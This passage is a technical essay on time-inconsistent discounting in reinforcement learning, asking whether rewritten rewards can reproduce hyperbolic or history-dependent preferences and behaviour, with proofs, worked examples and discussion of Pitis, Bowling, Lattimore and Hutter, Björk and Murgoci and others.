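Suppose the new environment pays a total of c before day 10. From day 10 on, it pays x if the person takes the 10 and y if the person waits. These totals can be any numbers and include all bonuses and penalties. On day 0, an ordinary agent compares c + x with c + y. On day 10 it has already received c, so it compares x with y. To match the person, it would need y to be larger than x on day 0 and x to be larger than y on day 10, which is impossible because x and y are the same on both days.

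The general argument also allows for chance. It has five premises:

1. The environment is fixed. The agent uses the same probabilities at every time and updates them only on what has happened.
2. The objective is fixed. The agent always ranks policies by total reward, so each complete history has one utility, the sum of its rewards.
3. The agent ranks uncertain outcomes by their expected utility.
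4. The two policies under comparison act alike until the choice arrives, and also in every case where it never arrives. They have therefore earned the same rewards by the time of the choice.
5. The choice arrives with a probability greater than 0.

Let h be the history that leads to the choice and p its probability. Let R(h) be the reward collected by then, and V_h(A) the expected reward still to come under policy A. With probability 1 − p events take some other course, in which both policies have the same expected total, M. The value of A at the start is then

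V_0(A) = p · (R(h) + V_h(A)) + (1 − p) · M.

The value of policy B has the same form, with V_h(B) in place of V_h(A). Subtracting one from the other gives

V_0(A) − V_0(B) = p · (V_h(A) − V_h(B)).

Since p is positive, both differences have the same sign, so the ordinary agent ranks A and B the same way at the start as it does at h. For a person's preference to reverse, the two signs would have to differ.

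However the environment computes its rewards, they define a single ranking of complete histories, and the person in the running example has two. By premise 2, every history-dependent reward function corresponds to a utility function over histories. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives a construction that shows the converse. For any utility function over histories, the reward at each step can be set to the amount by which that step raises the utility. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant.

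The argument also holds when the totals aren't finite. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if its expected total over the first n steps is at least as large for all sufficiently large n. By this rule, 2 every day beats 1 every day, although both totals are infinite. The equation above holds for each n after the step where the choice is made, so the signs still agree.

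### Giving up a premise

An agent's preferences could easily reverse if its probabilities changed without evidence. Suppose an agent with no discount is certain on day 0 that the reward of 12 will arrive, but on day 10 thinks it has only a 50% chance of arriving, although nothing has happened in between. It values the two options at 10 and 12 on day 0, but at 10 and 6 on day 10. This reversal comes from a fault in the agent's beliefs, like the failure to update in the hazard account, and changing the rewards can't cause that fault.

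The designer could also reproduce the person's preferences exactly by using a new reward function each day, with values of 0.909 and 1.000 on day 0, and 10 and 6 on day 10. But the agent's objective would then change over time, and the changing reward functions would just encode the person's discounting.

Expected utility looks like a more promising premise to drop. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) explains that an agent which values a high mean and a low variance is time-inconsistent, because variance is not linear in the probabilities. Bowling and colleagues describe a suitable case, in which an agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the agent maximises the mean of its total reward minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with mean 1.5 and variance 0.25,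 for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the random reward guarantees a total of 1, for a score of 1, so the agent plans to do that. But if the random reward turns out to be 1, no variance remains, and the agent now prefers choosing 1, for a total of 2, to choosing 0 as planned, for a total of 1.

This agent abandons its plan even though its objective never changed. But the example doesn't explain the reversal between the 10 and the 12, because nothing there is uncertain. Each plan is certain to produce one complete history, so any fixed ranking of histories puts the same one first on both days. *Decoupling Time and Risk* similarly notes that adding sensitivity to risk doesn't make an exponential discounter reverse, provided the risky rewards keep the same cash equivalents.

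The premise that past rewards are equal holds because an environment responds to actions, and both plans involve the same actions until day 10. A designer could add a day-0 action in which the person announces a plan, and then reward the announcement, but new actions are outside the question. Rewards that depend on the agent's policy itself, or on its available options, fall outside the definition of an environment used here.

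The last premise excludes only choices that never arise. If history h has probability 0 under every policy, the first self is indifferent between the options there, and the later self can rank them in any order. With continuous observations, such as an exact temperature, each individual history has probability 0, but the argument still applies to any set of histories with positive probability.

### Discount factors that multiply along the path

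A discount can depend on history without producing a conflict between selves. Suppose each step has its own discount factor, which may depend on the state and the action, and a reward's weight is the product of the factors for all earlier steps. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) gives an example from economics in which a consumer's discount factor moves at random between a low and a high value, with each spell lasting about a lifetime on average. The consumer maximises the expected sum of utilities, each weighted in this way.

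In the running example, suppose an unexpected bill arrives on day 9 with probability 0.3. The discount factor from day 10 to day 11 is 0.6 if the bill arrives and 0.9 if it doesn't, and all earlier factors are 1. On day 10, the reward of 12 is worth 7.2 to the person if the bill has arrived, so they take the 10 immediately. Otherwise it is worth 10.8, so they wait. On day 0 the person applies the same factors, so they already plan to choose this way, and they never want to change the plan later.

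To absorb this discount, we multiply the reward r_t at step t by all the earlier factors. In the example, the day 11 reward for waiting becomes 7.2 after a bill and 10.8 otherwise. Bowling and colleagues use the same construction, which they call "already discounted" rewards, for a designer who sets the rewards of a separate agent. The construction works for every self because, after any history h, it multiplies the values of all policies still available by the same number, the product of the factors up to h, so their order doesn't change.

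The environment must store some information about the past, since the payment on day 11 depends on what happened on day 9. It needs only one number, the product of the factors so far, and including that number in the state makes the rewards Markov again. Every factor must also be greater than 0. If one factor were 0, all later rewards in the new environment would be 0, and the ordinary agent would be indifferent between choices that still matter to the later selves.

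The same method works when factors depend on actions. Suppose borrowing money lowers the next factor from 0.9 to 0.6, and a reward of 10 lies one step ahead. Borrowing then reduces the reward's value to the earlier self from 9 to 6. The rewritten rewards include this loss of 3, so the ordinary agent has the same reason to avoid borrowing.

Some current RL programs learn factors of this kind. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to give each state a factor between 0.900 and 0.999, and reports gains over a fixed factor on simulated control tasks and in a four-week trial at the delivery company JD Logistics. The paper treats the factor mainly as a way to control how far errors in estimated values spread when the real aim is a long-run return, so it isn't a preference that the rewards need to preserve.

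### Discounts that start afresh

The person introduced earlier, whose k is 0.1 in ordinary weeks and 1 after a bill, is a different case. Each self applies its current k to its whole future. On day 0, in an ordinary week, the 10 is worth 10/2 = 5 and the 12 is worth 12/2.1 = 5.71, so the person plans to wait for the 12 whether or not a bill arrives. After a bill, the day-10 self takes the 10, as before.

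If the bill has a probability of 0.3, the day-0 self prefers "wait even after a bill" to "take the 10 after a bill" by 0.3 × 0.71 = 0.21. By the general argument, an ordinary agent with the same preference on day 0 must also prefer to wait once the bill has arrived. This holds for any history-dependent reward, including one that depends on whether the bill arrived.

In both examples, a bill makes the person less patient. When the discount factors multiply along the path, the day-0 self already takes this change into account in judging what to do after a bill. When k changes instead, the day-0 self judges that same choice with the patience it has on day 0.

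Lattimore and Hutter's proportionality condition extends from dates to histories and separates the two cases exactly. The version here is a derivation from the general argument, not a theorem of theirs. Let w_h(x) be the weight that the self at history h puts on a reward at a later history x, and let w_0 be the first self's weights. Assume that all weights are positive, that they depend on actions and observations but not on the size of the rewards, and that the agent always has at least two actions. Then rewriting the rewards can serve every self in every environment if and only if each history h that can occur has a positive number a_h such that

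w_h(x) = a_h · w_0(x) for every x that continues h.

One direction uses the earlier construction, in which the new environment gives a reward of w_0(x) · r(x) at each history x. After h, the ordinary agent's value for every policy is 1/a_h times the value for the self at h, so both rank the policies in the same order.

For the other direction, suppose some rewriting does serve every self. The general argument shows that the ordinary agent ranks policies that differ only after h the same way at the start and at h. The first self and the self at h must then agree about those policies too. Choose two continuations of h, x and y, that begin with different actions, and an environment that pays only at x and y. Set the two rewards so that the first self is indifferent between aiming for x and aiming for y. The self at h must also be indifferent. Both selves use the same probabilities of getting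 from h to x and to y, so these cancel, which leaves

w_h(x) / w_h(y) = w_0(x) / w_0(y).

If x and y begin with the same action, we can compare each with a third continuation that begins with a different action, so the same multiple, a_h, applies to every continuation of h.

Factors that multiply along the path pass this test, with a_h equal to 1 divided by the product of the factors up to h. The person whose k changes fails it. After a bill, the day-10 self gives day 11 0.5 times the weight of day 10, while the day-0 self gives it 0.952 times the weight. This person fails even in a quiet week, although both selves would then wait for the 12. The day-0 self is indifferent between 10 on day 10 and 10.50 on day 11, but the day-10 self needs 11 on day 11, so a later reward of 10.75 would cause a reversal without any bill.

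### When the rewards can be Markov

Decision theorists start from conditions on preferences, called axioms, and work out what kind of reward can represent any preferences that satisfy them.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) starts with an agent whose preferences between policies depend on its current state but not on the time or on earlier history. Four of the paper's seven axioms are versions of the standard von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions for expected utility. Another requires the agent to be indifferent between policies that lead to the same behaviour. A sixth, dynamic consistency, requires it to rank later policies the same way just before and just after it takes an action. The last requires the effect of a change in policy to shrink towards zero as the change moves further into the future.

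From these axioms Pitis derives a rule for the utility of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π:

U(s, a then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)],

where s′ is the next state. The proof uses the fact that the agent has the same ranking of later policies before and after the action, and measures it by expected utility both times. Two such scales can differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant, like Fahrenheit and Celsius. The constant is the reward R and the multiplier is the discount factor Γ. The axioms don't require Γ to be the same in every state.

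Pitis shows that a constant discount factor can fail to reproduce even a consistent agent's preferences. In his example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path, and can step down a level but never climb back. He gives staying high a utility of 50, staying in the middle 0 and staying low 100, and also assigns utilities to four routes that step down on the way. If we choose rewards to fit the optimal policy with a constant factor of 0.9, staying high gets a value of −30 and staying in the middle −20, which reverses their order. Every constant factor below 1 gives the wrong order. A factor that depends on the state and action can fit all the values.

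The discount factor for a single step can even be greater than 1. If the factor between day 10 and day 11 were 1.2, a reward of 10 on day 11 would be worth 12 on day 10. This causes no inconsistency if every self applies the same factor to that step, and a reward function can absorb it as easily as any other factor. Earlier theories ruled out such factors because an agent that repeated the step forever could have an infinite value. Pitis replies that an agent needs no preferences about sequences that can't occur, such as a chess player making the same opening move again and again, but he still requires discounting in the long run.

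Pitis also proves that a constant factor is enough if only the best policy matters. For any constant factor γ below 1, exactly one reward function keeps the optimal policy optimal and gives each state and action its correct value under that policy:

R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γ · E[U\*(s′)],

where U\* is the utility when the agent acts optimally afterwards. Worse policies may still be in the wrong order, as on the cliff. That matters for any agent that doesn't find the optimal policy, and Pitis suspects that this may include every agent with realistically complicated preferences.

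Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories instead. They set out to test the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, that maximising expected total reward can express everything we mean by goals. The standard axioms of expected utility are enough for a history-dependent reward. A Markov reward, which for them depends only on the latest observation and action, needs one more condition. For every possible step t there must be a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any two futures A and B,

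u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B)).

Putting the same step before both futures may shrink the difference between them, but always by the same proportion. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if a Markov reward with step-dependent discounting can represent them. If γ(t) can be any non-negative number, the extra condition is equivalent to the simpler condition that adding the same first step to two futures never changes which is better.

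The day-0 self with k = 1 violates the simpler condition on its own. It prefers 10 now to 12 tomorrow (10 against 6), but if we put ten empty days before both, it prefers the 12 (0.909 against 1.000). A Markov reward therefore can't represent this self unless the observations include the date. A history-dependent reward still can, by using those weighted values as the rewards, but it can't resolve the disagreement between two selves.

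Bowling and colleagues discuss the objection that people often break the axioms of expected utility. They reply that a person's goal differs from their behaviour in pursuing it, and that the theorem applies when goals can be stated rationally. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it doesn't settle which self's ranking counts as the goal of the person in the running example.

### Several objectives with different discount rates

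An agent's preferences can be inconsistent over time even when every part of its objective is Markov and discounted exponentially. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of a person who can work or play each day. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and working gives 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. The person values a plan by adding the two discounted totals.

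| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Tomorrow the person faces the same table and again prefers to play for one more day. A naive person therefore plays forever and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

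Pitis proves that this problem is general. When objectives may have different discount factors, no method can combine them into an overall preference that meets all of his conditions, except in trivial cases with too few distinct policies. The overall preference must follow expected utility, be dynamically consistent and not depend on past history. The agent must be indifferent between two prospects that are equally good on every objective (Pareto indifference). The method must also work for any set of objectives and give each of them some influence.

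The proof calculates one difference in two ways. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, expected utility and Pareto indifference together imply that the overall value is a weighted sum of the values of the separate objectives, with fixed weights w_1 and w_2. Take two plans that begin with the same action, and let D_1 and D_2 be the differences between them on each objective just after that action. Seen from before the action, each difference shrinks by its own discount factor, so the overall difference is

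w_1 γ_1 D_1 + w_2 γ_2 D_2.

But the overall preference is consistent and Markov too, so it has a discount factor γ of its own, and the same difference must equal

γ · (w_1 D_1 + w_2 D_2).

If two plans are equally good on the second objective, then D_2 = 0, and the two expressions can be equal only if γ = γ_1. Similarly, two plans that are equally good on the first objective require γ = γ_2. Choosing at random between policies makes it possible to find such pairs. For the person who works and plays, γ would have to be both 0.5 and 0.9.

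Pitis fixes this by letting the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68. The person therefore goes to work as planned.

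This applies the method of multiplying factors along the path to each objective separately. For an ordinary agent, the reward for playing is 0.5 on day 0, 0.25 on day 1 and 0.125 on day 2, and the reward for working is 0.3, 0.27 and 0.243. The same action in the same state now gives different rewards on different days, so the rewards are no longer Markov. Adding one number per objective to the state makes them Markov again and takes far less memory than storing the full history. The agent may also keep its own discount factor. Pitis leaves open what that factor should be and treats this as both an ethical and a technical question, because it affects how we compare value at different times.

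### Groups as agents

Economists had found a similar conflict in groups. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) describes a two-person household, Constantine and Patience, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. They share everything they consume and choose whatever gives the larger sum of their discounted utilities. Offered 10 today or 15 tomorrow, they compare 10 + 10 = 20 with 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 and take the 10. If both rewards are a day later, they compare 13 with 13.35 and prefer to wait. The delay changes the household's choice, although it would never change which reward either member prefers individually.

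Jackson and Yariv prove that whenever members of a group discount at different rates, any rule that respects unanimous preferences must either follow a single member or be time-inconsistent. If the rule adds up weighted utilities, the inconsistency is always a present bias. Both this working paper and the journal version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), report that voting does not solve the problem, because non-dictatorial voting methods produce intransitive choices. In the working paper's experiments, subjects chose payments for other people who had different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

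If the members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of γᵗ is 1/(1 + t), so the group discounts hyperbolically. The person in the running example, with k = 1, therefore behaves like a large committee of exponential discounters. The one sixth of members with a factor above 0.833 always prefer the 12, and the rest always prefer the 10. On day 0 the patient minority decides the outcome, because rewards ten days away hardly matter to the others. On day 10 the others care a great deal about the 10, which is now immediate, so the total favours it.

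Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines two other properties. Time invariance means that each self ranks its own future by the same rule, as with a sliding discount. Stationarity means that one self's ranking of two futures stays the same if both are delayed by the same amount. Any two of time consistency, time invariance and stationarity imply the third. Skalse and Abate define consistency by shifting rewards along a single discount curve, which is stationarity, but this is equivalent to time consistency for the sliding discounts they study. A group that accounts for members with different discount factors can't be stationary, but it can be time-consistent if it gives up time invariance.

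Millner and Heal prove that a group that adds up its members' utilities is consistent if and only if each member's weight changes in proportion to that member's discount factor at every step. This is a published version of the proportionality condition for groups, and the group's preferences are also indexed by history. On day 1, Constantine's weight falls to 0.5 and Patience's to 0.8. The household then compares 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 with 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, and waits as planned. In the large committee, updating the weights makes the 10 and the 12 worth 0.909 and 1.000 on day 10, the same as on day 0.

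This remedy steadily shifts power to the patient members, which may seem unfair to the impatient ones. Millner and Heal show that the result depends on how we measure welfare. If a member's welfare includes their past as well as their future, all discounted to the starting date, fixed weights produce the same group choices as the shifting ones. Constantine has less say over later days because, judged from the start, he cared mostly about the early ones, and the group already counted that in his favour. We can't tell from the members' choices which measure is right, because each member ranks the future the same way under both. Millner and Heal think time invariance is hard to defend within a single group but more plausible when a new generation takes over the decisions.

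Pitis has a similar worry about his own remedy. In the example of work and play, the weight on play falls to about 0.001 after ten days, but the weight on work falls only to 0.35. The person on day 10 may enjoy playing as much as ever, but their first self has in effect decided for them. Pitis argues that consistency is therefore a poor guide to policy over long periods, and suggests a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the agent keeps a share η of the weights it has carried forward and takes the rest from the current self.

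He tests this on a person who, over the first ten days, gradually comes to value only occasional play. The last column of the table shows how valuable the resulting behaviour is to the first self.

| η | What the agent does | Value to the first self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
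| 0.98 | plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

For η below 1, later weights are no longer multiples of the first self's weights, so no single reward function can reproduce every self's ranking. The conflict can still be settled with little loss to the first self. At η = 0.98, it loses only 0.002, and after a 50-day wait the later selves get the occasional play they have come to want.

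## Can a rewritten environment at least reproduce the person's behaviour?

No fixed reward function can rank the 12 first on day 0 and the 10 first on day 10. But in the running example the person chooses only once, on day 10, and an ordinary agent makes the same choice if the environment rewards the two options with their day-10 values of 10 and 6.

A rewritten environment reproduces the person's behaviour if the ordinary agent's best policy chooses the same actions as the person. This is a much weaker requirement than absorbing the discount, because the agent can rank the policies it rejects in any order.

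### Paying the agent to copy a policy

An environment can reproduce any deterministic policy. Suppose we know which action the person takes after every history. Number the steps from 1, and let the new environment give a reward of 2^(−t) at step t if the agent's action matches the person's, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always matches receives 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. A mismatch at step t loses 2^(−t), which no later action can recover, so the only optimal policy is to match every time. The same is true after a history that already contains mismatches, because the remaining rewards depend only on matching from then on. The total never exceeds 1, so these rewards also satisfy Legg and Hutter's limit.

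The construction uses no facts about how the person values anything. It would work as well for someone who takes the 10 only on prime-numbered dates. The designer must know the whole policy before writing the rewards, so they can't use the rewards to predict a choice they haven't already worked out.

The matching rewards also don't reproduce the person's behaviour when the environment changes. If the reward on day 11 rises from 12 to 25, the hyperbolic person with k = 1 waits, because 25 is worth 12.5 to them on day 10. An agent given the matching rewards still takes the 10. Describing the person as having k = 1 predicts their choice correctly in both cases, because it separates how the person values time from what the environment offers.

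Policies that choose at random are an exception. An ordinary agent values a random policy at the average value of the deterministic policies it mixes, so it can never rank the mixture above all of them. The designer can at most make the agent indifferent between the actions the person picks from at random.

### Resolute and naive agents

The designer also has to decide whether to copy a resolute, a naive or a sophisticated agent. The resolute agent is the easiest to copy, because the designer only has to multiply each reward by the first self's weight and doesn't need to know the policy. The same weights work if the 12 becomes a 25.

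No such method works for the naive agent, as Lattimore and Hutter's postponing agent shows. It looks only one step ahead, keeps putting off a reward that grows from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and receives nothing. Multiplying these rewards by positive weights can't reproduce this behaviour, because an ordinary agent would still prefer taking the reward at any step to never taking it. The designer would have to reward the agent for waiting or punish it for taking the reward, and the new rewards would no longer reflect the value of the old ones.

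Lattimore and Hutter also consider an exponential discounter in the same environment. With a discount factor of 0.9, cashing in at step 1, 2, 3 or 4 is worth 0.500, 0.600, 0.608 or 0.583 at the start, so the agent cashes in at step 3 and receives 3/4. They also point out that many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead, which amounts to using the postponing agent's discount with a longer horizon. This rarely seems to cause serious problems, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

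*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reports endless postponement in a running program. The experiment used AIXIjs, a web-based simulator for general RL agents, and gave the agent full knowledge of its environment. At each step the agent could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1000, which required choosing the other action six times in a row. It planned up to 10 steps ahead and made a new plan at every step, as a naive agent does. Over 200 steps, always taking the 4 earned 792 in total, while always working towards the 1000 earned 33,000.

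With exponential discounting, the agent always followed the plan it made one step earlier. It took the 4 for discount factors up to 0.4 and worked towards the 1000 for factors of 0.6 and above. At 0.5 it wavered between the two, which Lamont and colleagues attribute to errors in the program's approximate search.

They then tried 11 values of the hyperbolic parameter. At a value of 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 now and begin working towards the 1000 at the next step. It never began, so all 200 actions broke the previous step's plan, and the agent earned 792. Agents that had planned to take the 4 every time chose the same actions and earned the same total. The matching rewards would therefore be identical for both kinds of agent, although only the first kind planned to work towards the 1000.

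The value 1.8 is hard to interpret because larger values make the agent more patient in the reported results but should make it less patient under the formula that Lamont and colleagues print, which is 1/(1+kt) in the notation used here. By that formula, an agent with k = 1.8 values the 1000 at 100 from five steps away and should start at once. It would postpone only if k were above about 8.

### The game between selves

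To find what a sophisticated agent does, Lattimore and Hutter treat its selves as players in a game, with one player for each time step. Each player chooses only the action at its own step, but judges the whole sequence of rewards by its own weights. If the game has a last step, we can solve it backwards. We find the last player's best action, then the best action of the player before, who can predict what the last player will do, and so on. The result is an equilibrium policy, in which no player gains by changing its own action, even after histories that the policy never reaches.

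In their three-step example, the agent can stop at once, or continue and collect a reward early or late. The first self weights the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. The second self weights steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1.

| Route | Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | not reached |
| Continue, then collect early | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
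| Continue, then collect late | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The agent has no decision to make at step 3. At step 2, the second self collects early because it values that at 9 and waiting at 6. The first self can predict this, so it stops at once for 8 instead of continuing for 5. A resolute agent would continue and collect late, which is worth 9 to the first self. A naive agent would continue with the same plan but then collect early, which is worth only 5 to the first self.

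Suppose we reduce the early reward from 3 to 1. The second self values collecting early at 3 and collecting late at 6, so it collects late. The first self can therefore continue and get 9. Lowering the reward has led the sophisticated agent to choose the route that contains it. This never happens to an agent that maximises a sum with one fixed list of weights, because lowering a reward on a route can't make that route more attractive to it. Lattimore and Hutter combine the two versions in one environment that leads to each with probability 1/2, and conclude that no single list of discount weights produces the sophisticated agent's policy. Multiplying the rewards by dated weights therefore fails to reproduce the behaviour of sophisticated agents too.

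### When foresight makes things worse

In this example, foresight improved the first self's result from 5 to 8, but it can also do harm. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) describes a person with a coupon for one film, to be used on one of the next four Saturdays. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 in successive weeks. The person has quasi-hyperbolic weights with b = 0.5 and d = 1, so any future film counts for half its value.

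A naive person expects to wait for the last film, which is worth 6.5 to them in advance. That is more than the 3 and 5 they would get from the films on the first two Saturdays, so they wait. On the third Saturday the film is worth 8, which is more than 6.5, so they use the coupon.

A sophisticated person works backwards. On the third Saturday, they would take the 8 instead of waiting for the 13. Waiting on the second Saturday therefore leads to the 8, which is worth only 4 in advance, so they would take the 5. Waiting on the first Saturday leads to the 5, which is worth only 2.5 in advance, so they take the 3. The sophisticated person sees the worst of the four films because they correctly predict that their later selves will be impatient.

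The naive person does better even by the first Saturday's weights, under which a film worth 8 two weeks later counts for 4 and that day's film counts for 3. This is possible because an equilibrium only rules out gains from changing a single self's action. The first self can't get the film worth 8 by waiting, because the second self would then see the film worth 5.

The result changes if the person instead has to miss one of the four films to finish a report. The naive person always finds it slightly better to miss next week's film than this week's, and ends up missing the best one. The sophisticated person knows that on the third Saturday they would put the report off again. On the second Saturday they therefore compare losing 5 now with losing the 13 later, which counts for 6.5, and write the report. (On the first Saturday they leave it for the second, because losing 5 a week later counts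 for only 2.5.)

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that a small present bias can seriously harm only naive people when the cost is immediate, and only sophisticated people when the reward is immediate. So a designer who wants to reproduce someone's behaviour has to know how well that person predicts their own choices. In the coupon example, the sophisticated person sees a film worth 3 and the naive person sees one worth 8, although both have the same discount function and options.

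### An extra reward for the change of self

The policy-matching rewards can copy a sophisticated agent's behaviour, but they don't reflect how much each option is worth to each self. *A Theory of Markovian Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Discrete Time* (Björk and Murgoci, 2014) provides a more informative construction. It extends the Bellman equation, the standard equation of RL, which computes the value of a state from the reward for the next action and the value of the next state.

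For a discounting agent, we can derive the extended equation in a few steps. As before, w(t, u) is the weight that the self on day t puts on a reward on day u. Let r(x, a) be the reward for action a in state x, and let x′ be the next state. Suppose all later selves follow the equilibrium policy, and define two values:

- V(t, x) is the value of being in state x on day t, as judged by the self on day t.
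- F(t, x′) is the value of everything from day t+1 onwards, starting in state x′, also as judged by the self on day t.

The self on day t can choose only its own action, so

V(t, x) = max over a of { w(t, t) · r(x, a) + E[F(t, x′)] }.

The Bellman equation for an ordinary agent would have V(t+1, x′) in place of F(t, x′). Both terms value the same future rewards, but V(t+1, x′) uses the next self's weights and F(t, x′) uses the present self's. If we add V(t+1, x′) and subtract it again, the equation becomes

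V(t, x) = max over a of { w(t, t) · r(x, a) + E[F(t, x′) − V(t+1, x′)] + E[V(t+1, x′)] }.

If we treat the first two terms as the reward for action a, the equation is exactly the one for an ordinary agent that adds up its rewards. The extra reward, F(t, x′) − V(t+1, x′), corrects for the difference between how today's self and tomorrow's self value the same future.

Björk and Murgoci prove that every time-inconsistent problem in their class has an associated time-consistent problem whose optimal policy and value are the equilibrium policy and value of the original. Their class also includes preferences that depend on the starting state, and objectives such as a high mean with a low variance.

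In the running example, the sophisticated person takes the reward of 10 on day 10. On day 9 that reward is worth 10/2 = 5 to them, but on day 10 it will be worth 10. The new environment therefore gives a reward of 5 − 10 = −5 on day 9. The same calculation gives the other rewards.

| Day and action | Original reward | Extra reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0, let the day pass | 0 | 0.909 − 1.000 | −0.091 |
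| Day 8, let the day pass | 0 | 3.33 − 5 | −1.67 |
| Day 9, let the day pass | 0 | 5 − 10 | −5 |
| Day 10, take the 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Day 10, wait | 0 | 6 − 12 | −6 |
| Day 11, receive the 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

On day 10, the ordinary agent values taking the 10 at 10 and waiting for the 12 at −6 + 12 = 6, the same values the person assigns. The new rewards for days 0 to 9 add up to −9.091, so on day 0 the agent values taking the 10 at 10 − 9.091 = 0.909, as the person does. But it values waiting for the 12 at 6 − 9.091 = −3.091, whereas the person values waiting at 1.000 and would choose it if they could commit in advance.

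The construction preserves how each self compares its own possible actions, given what later selves will do, but not how an early self compares plans for later selves. The person can't choose on day 0 what to do on day 10, so reproducing their behaviour doesn't require preserving their day-0 comparison of plans for day 10. The construction therefore doesn't conflict with the impossibility result for preferences.

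The difference matters once a commitment device is available. Suppose the person can give up 0.05 on day 0 for a device that removes the option of taking the 10. The sophisticated person uses it, because 1.000 − 0.05 is more than 0.909. If we add this action to the rewritten environment without changing the other rewards, the ordinary agent refuses the device, because using it is worth −3.141 and refusing it is worth 0.909. The designer has to solve the new game and recalculate the rewards. The new rewards include −0.141 on day 0 for using the device, which is then worth 0.95 to the ordinary agent, so the agent uses it.

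So these rewards have the same weakness as the policy-matching ones. To calculate F, the designer must know the equilibrium, because F depends on what later selves will do. In a problem with a last day, the designer can work backwards and find each later choice before it is needed. But by the time the rewards are complete, the designer has already found the policy they are meant to produce.

### Learning the rewards and the policy together

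In *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, Guo, Huang and Yu (2026) call this dependence circular. They agree with a 2021 book by Björk and colleagues that the circularity makes the associated problem a poor tool for analysis, but they base a learning method on it. They work in continuous time, where the difference between one self's valuation and the next self's becomes a rate of change.

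Guo and colleagues' algorithm alternates between two stages. It begins with a guess at how each self values the future. In the first stage, it treats the guess as correct, calculates the modified rewards and improves the policy with a standard RL method, as it would for any time-consistent problem. In the second stage, it keeps the policy fixed and re-estimates, from observed outcomes, how each self would value the future under that policy. The new estimates change the rewards, and the algorithm repeats both stages. If the policy and the estimates stop changing, the policy is the best response to the future it produces. They prove that such a fixed point is an equilibrium, provided the functions involved are smooth enough.

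They tested the method on two simulated investment problems with known solutions. In the first, an investor wants high expected wealth with low variance. After 10,000 training episodes, the learned policy and values closely matched the theoretical ones. A variant that learned random policies was less accurate on average and more sensitive to its settings.

In the second problem, a fund manager tries to keep a portfolio close to a market index and discounts future errors by an average of two exponential curves. The learned policy again matched the theoretical one, this time after 1,000 episodes. Guo and colleagues also compared two weightings of the curves. The first gave one curve a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1, while the second gave the first curve all the weight, which makes the manager an exponential discounter. The learned values and policies varied much more across independent runs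 under the non-exponential discount.

Guo and colleagues attribute this to the repeated estimation of how each self values the future. The comparison only partly supports that explanation, because the exponential version differed in both its discounting and its algorithm, which was simpler and had no second stage. The successes also came under favourable conditions. In both problems, they built the known form of the solution into the functions that the program learned, so it mostly had to find a few correct numbers. Their convergence proof covers the repeated estimation in the second stage, but doesn't guarantee that the whole alternation converges.

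### Discount factors that change with age

Age-dependent discounts lead to the same kind of game. Gan and colleagues illustrate the reversal with a choice between a reward of 100 at step 3 and a reward of 110 at step 4. At step 0 the agent's discount factor is 0.95, so the extra step reduces the 110 to 104.5 and the agent plans to wait. At step 1 its discount factor is 0.75, which reduces the 110 to 82.5, so the agent now prefers the 100.

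In another of their examples, the first self has a factor of 0.1 and all later selves have 0.8. The agent starts in a place where it can stay and collect 4 at every step. It can also travel to a second place and back repeatedly, earning 0 on the way out and 10 on the way back. Or it can move to a third place, earning 4 for the move and 3 at every step after that, but it can't return.

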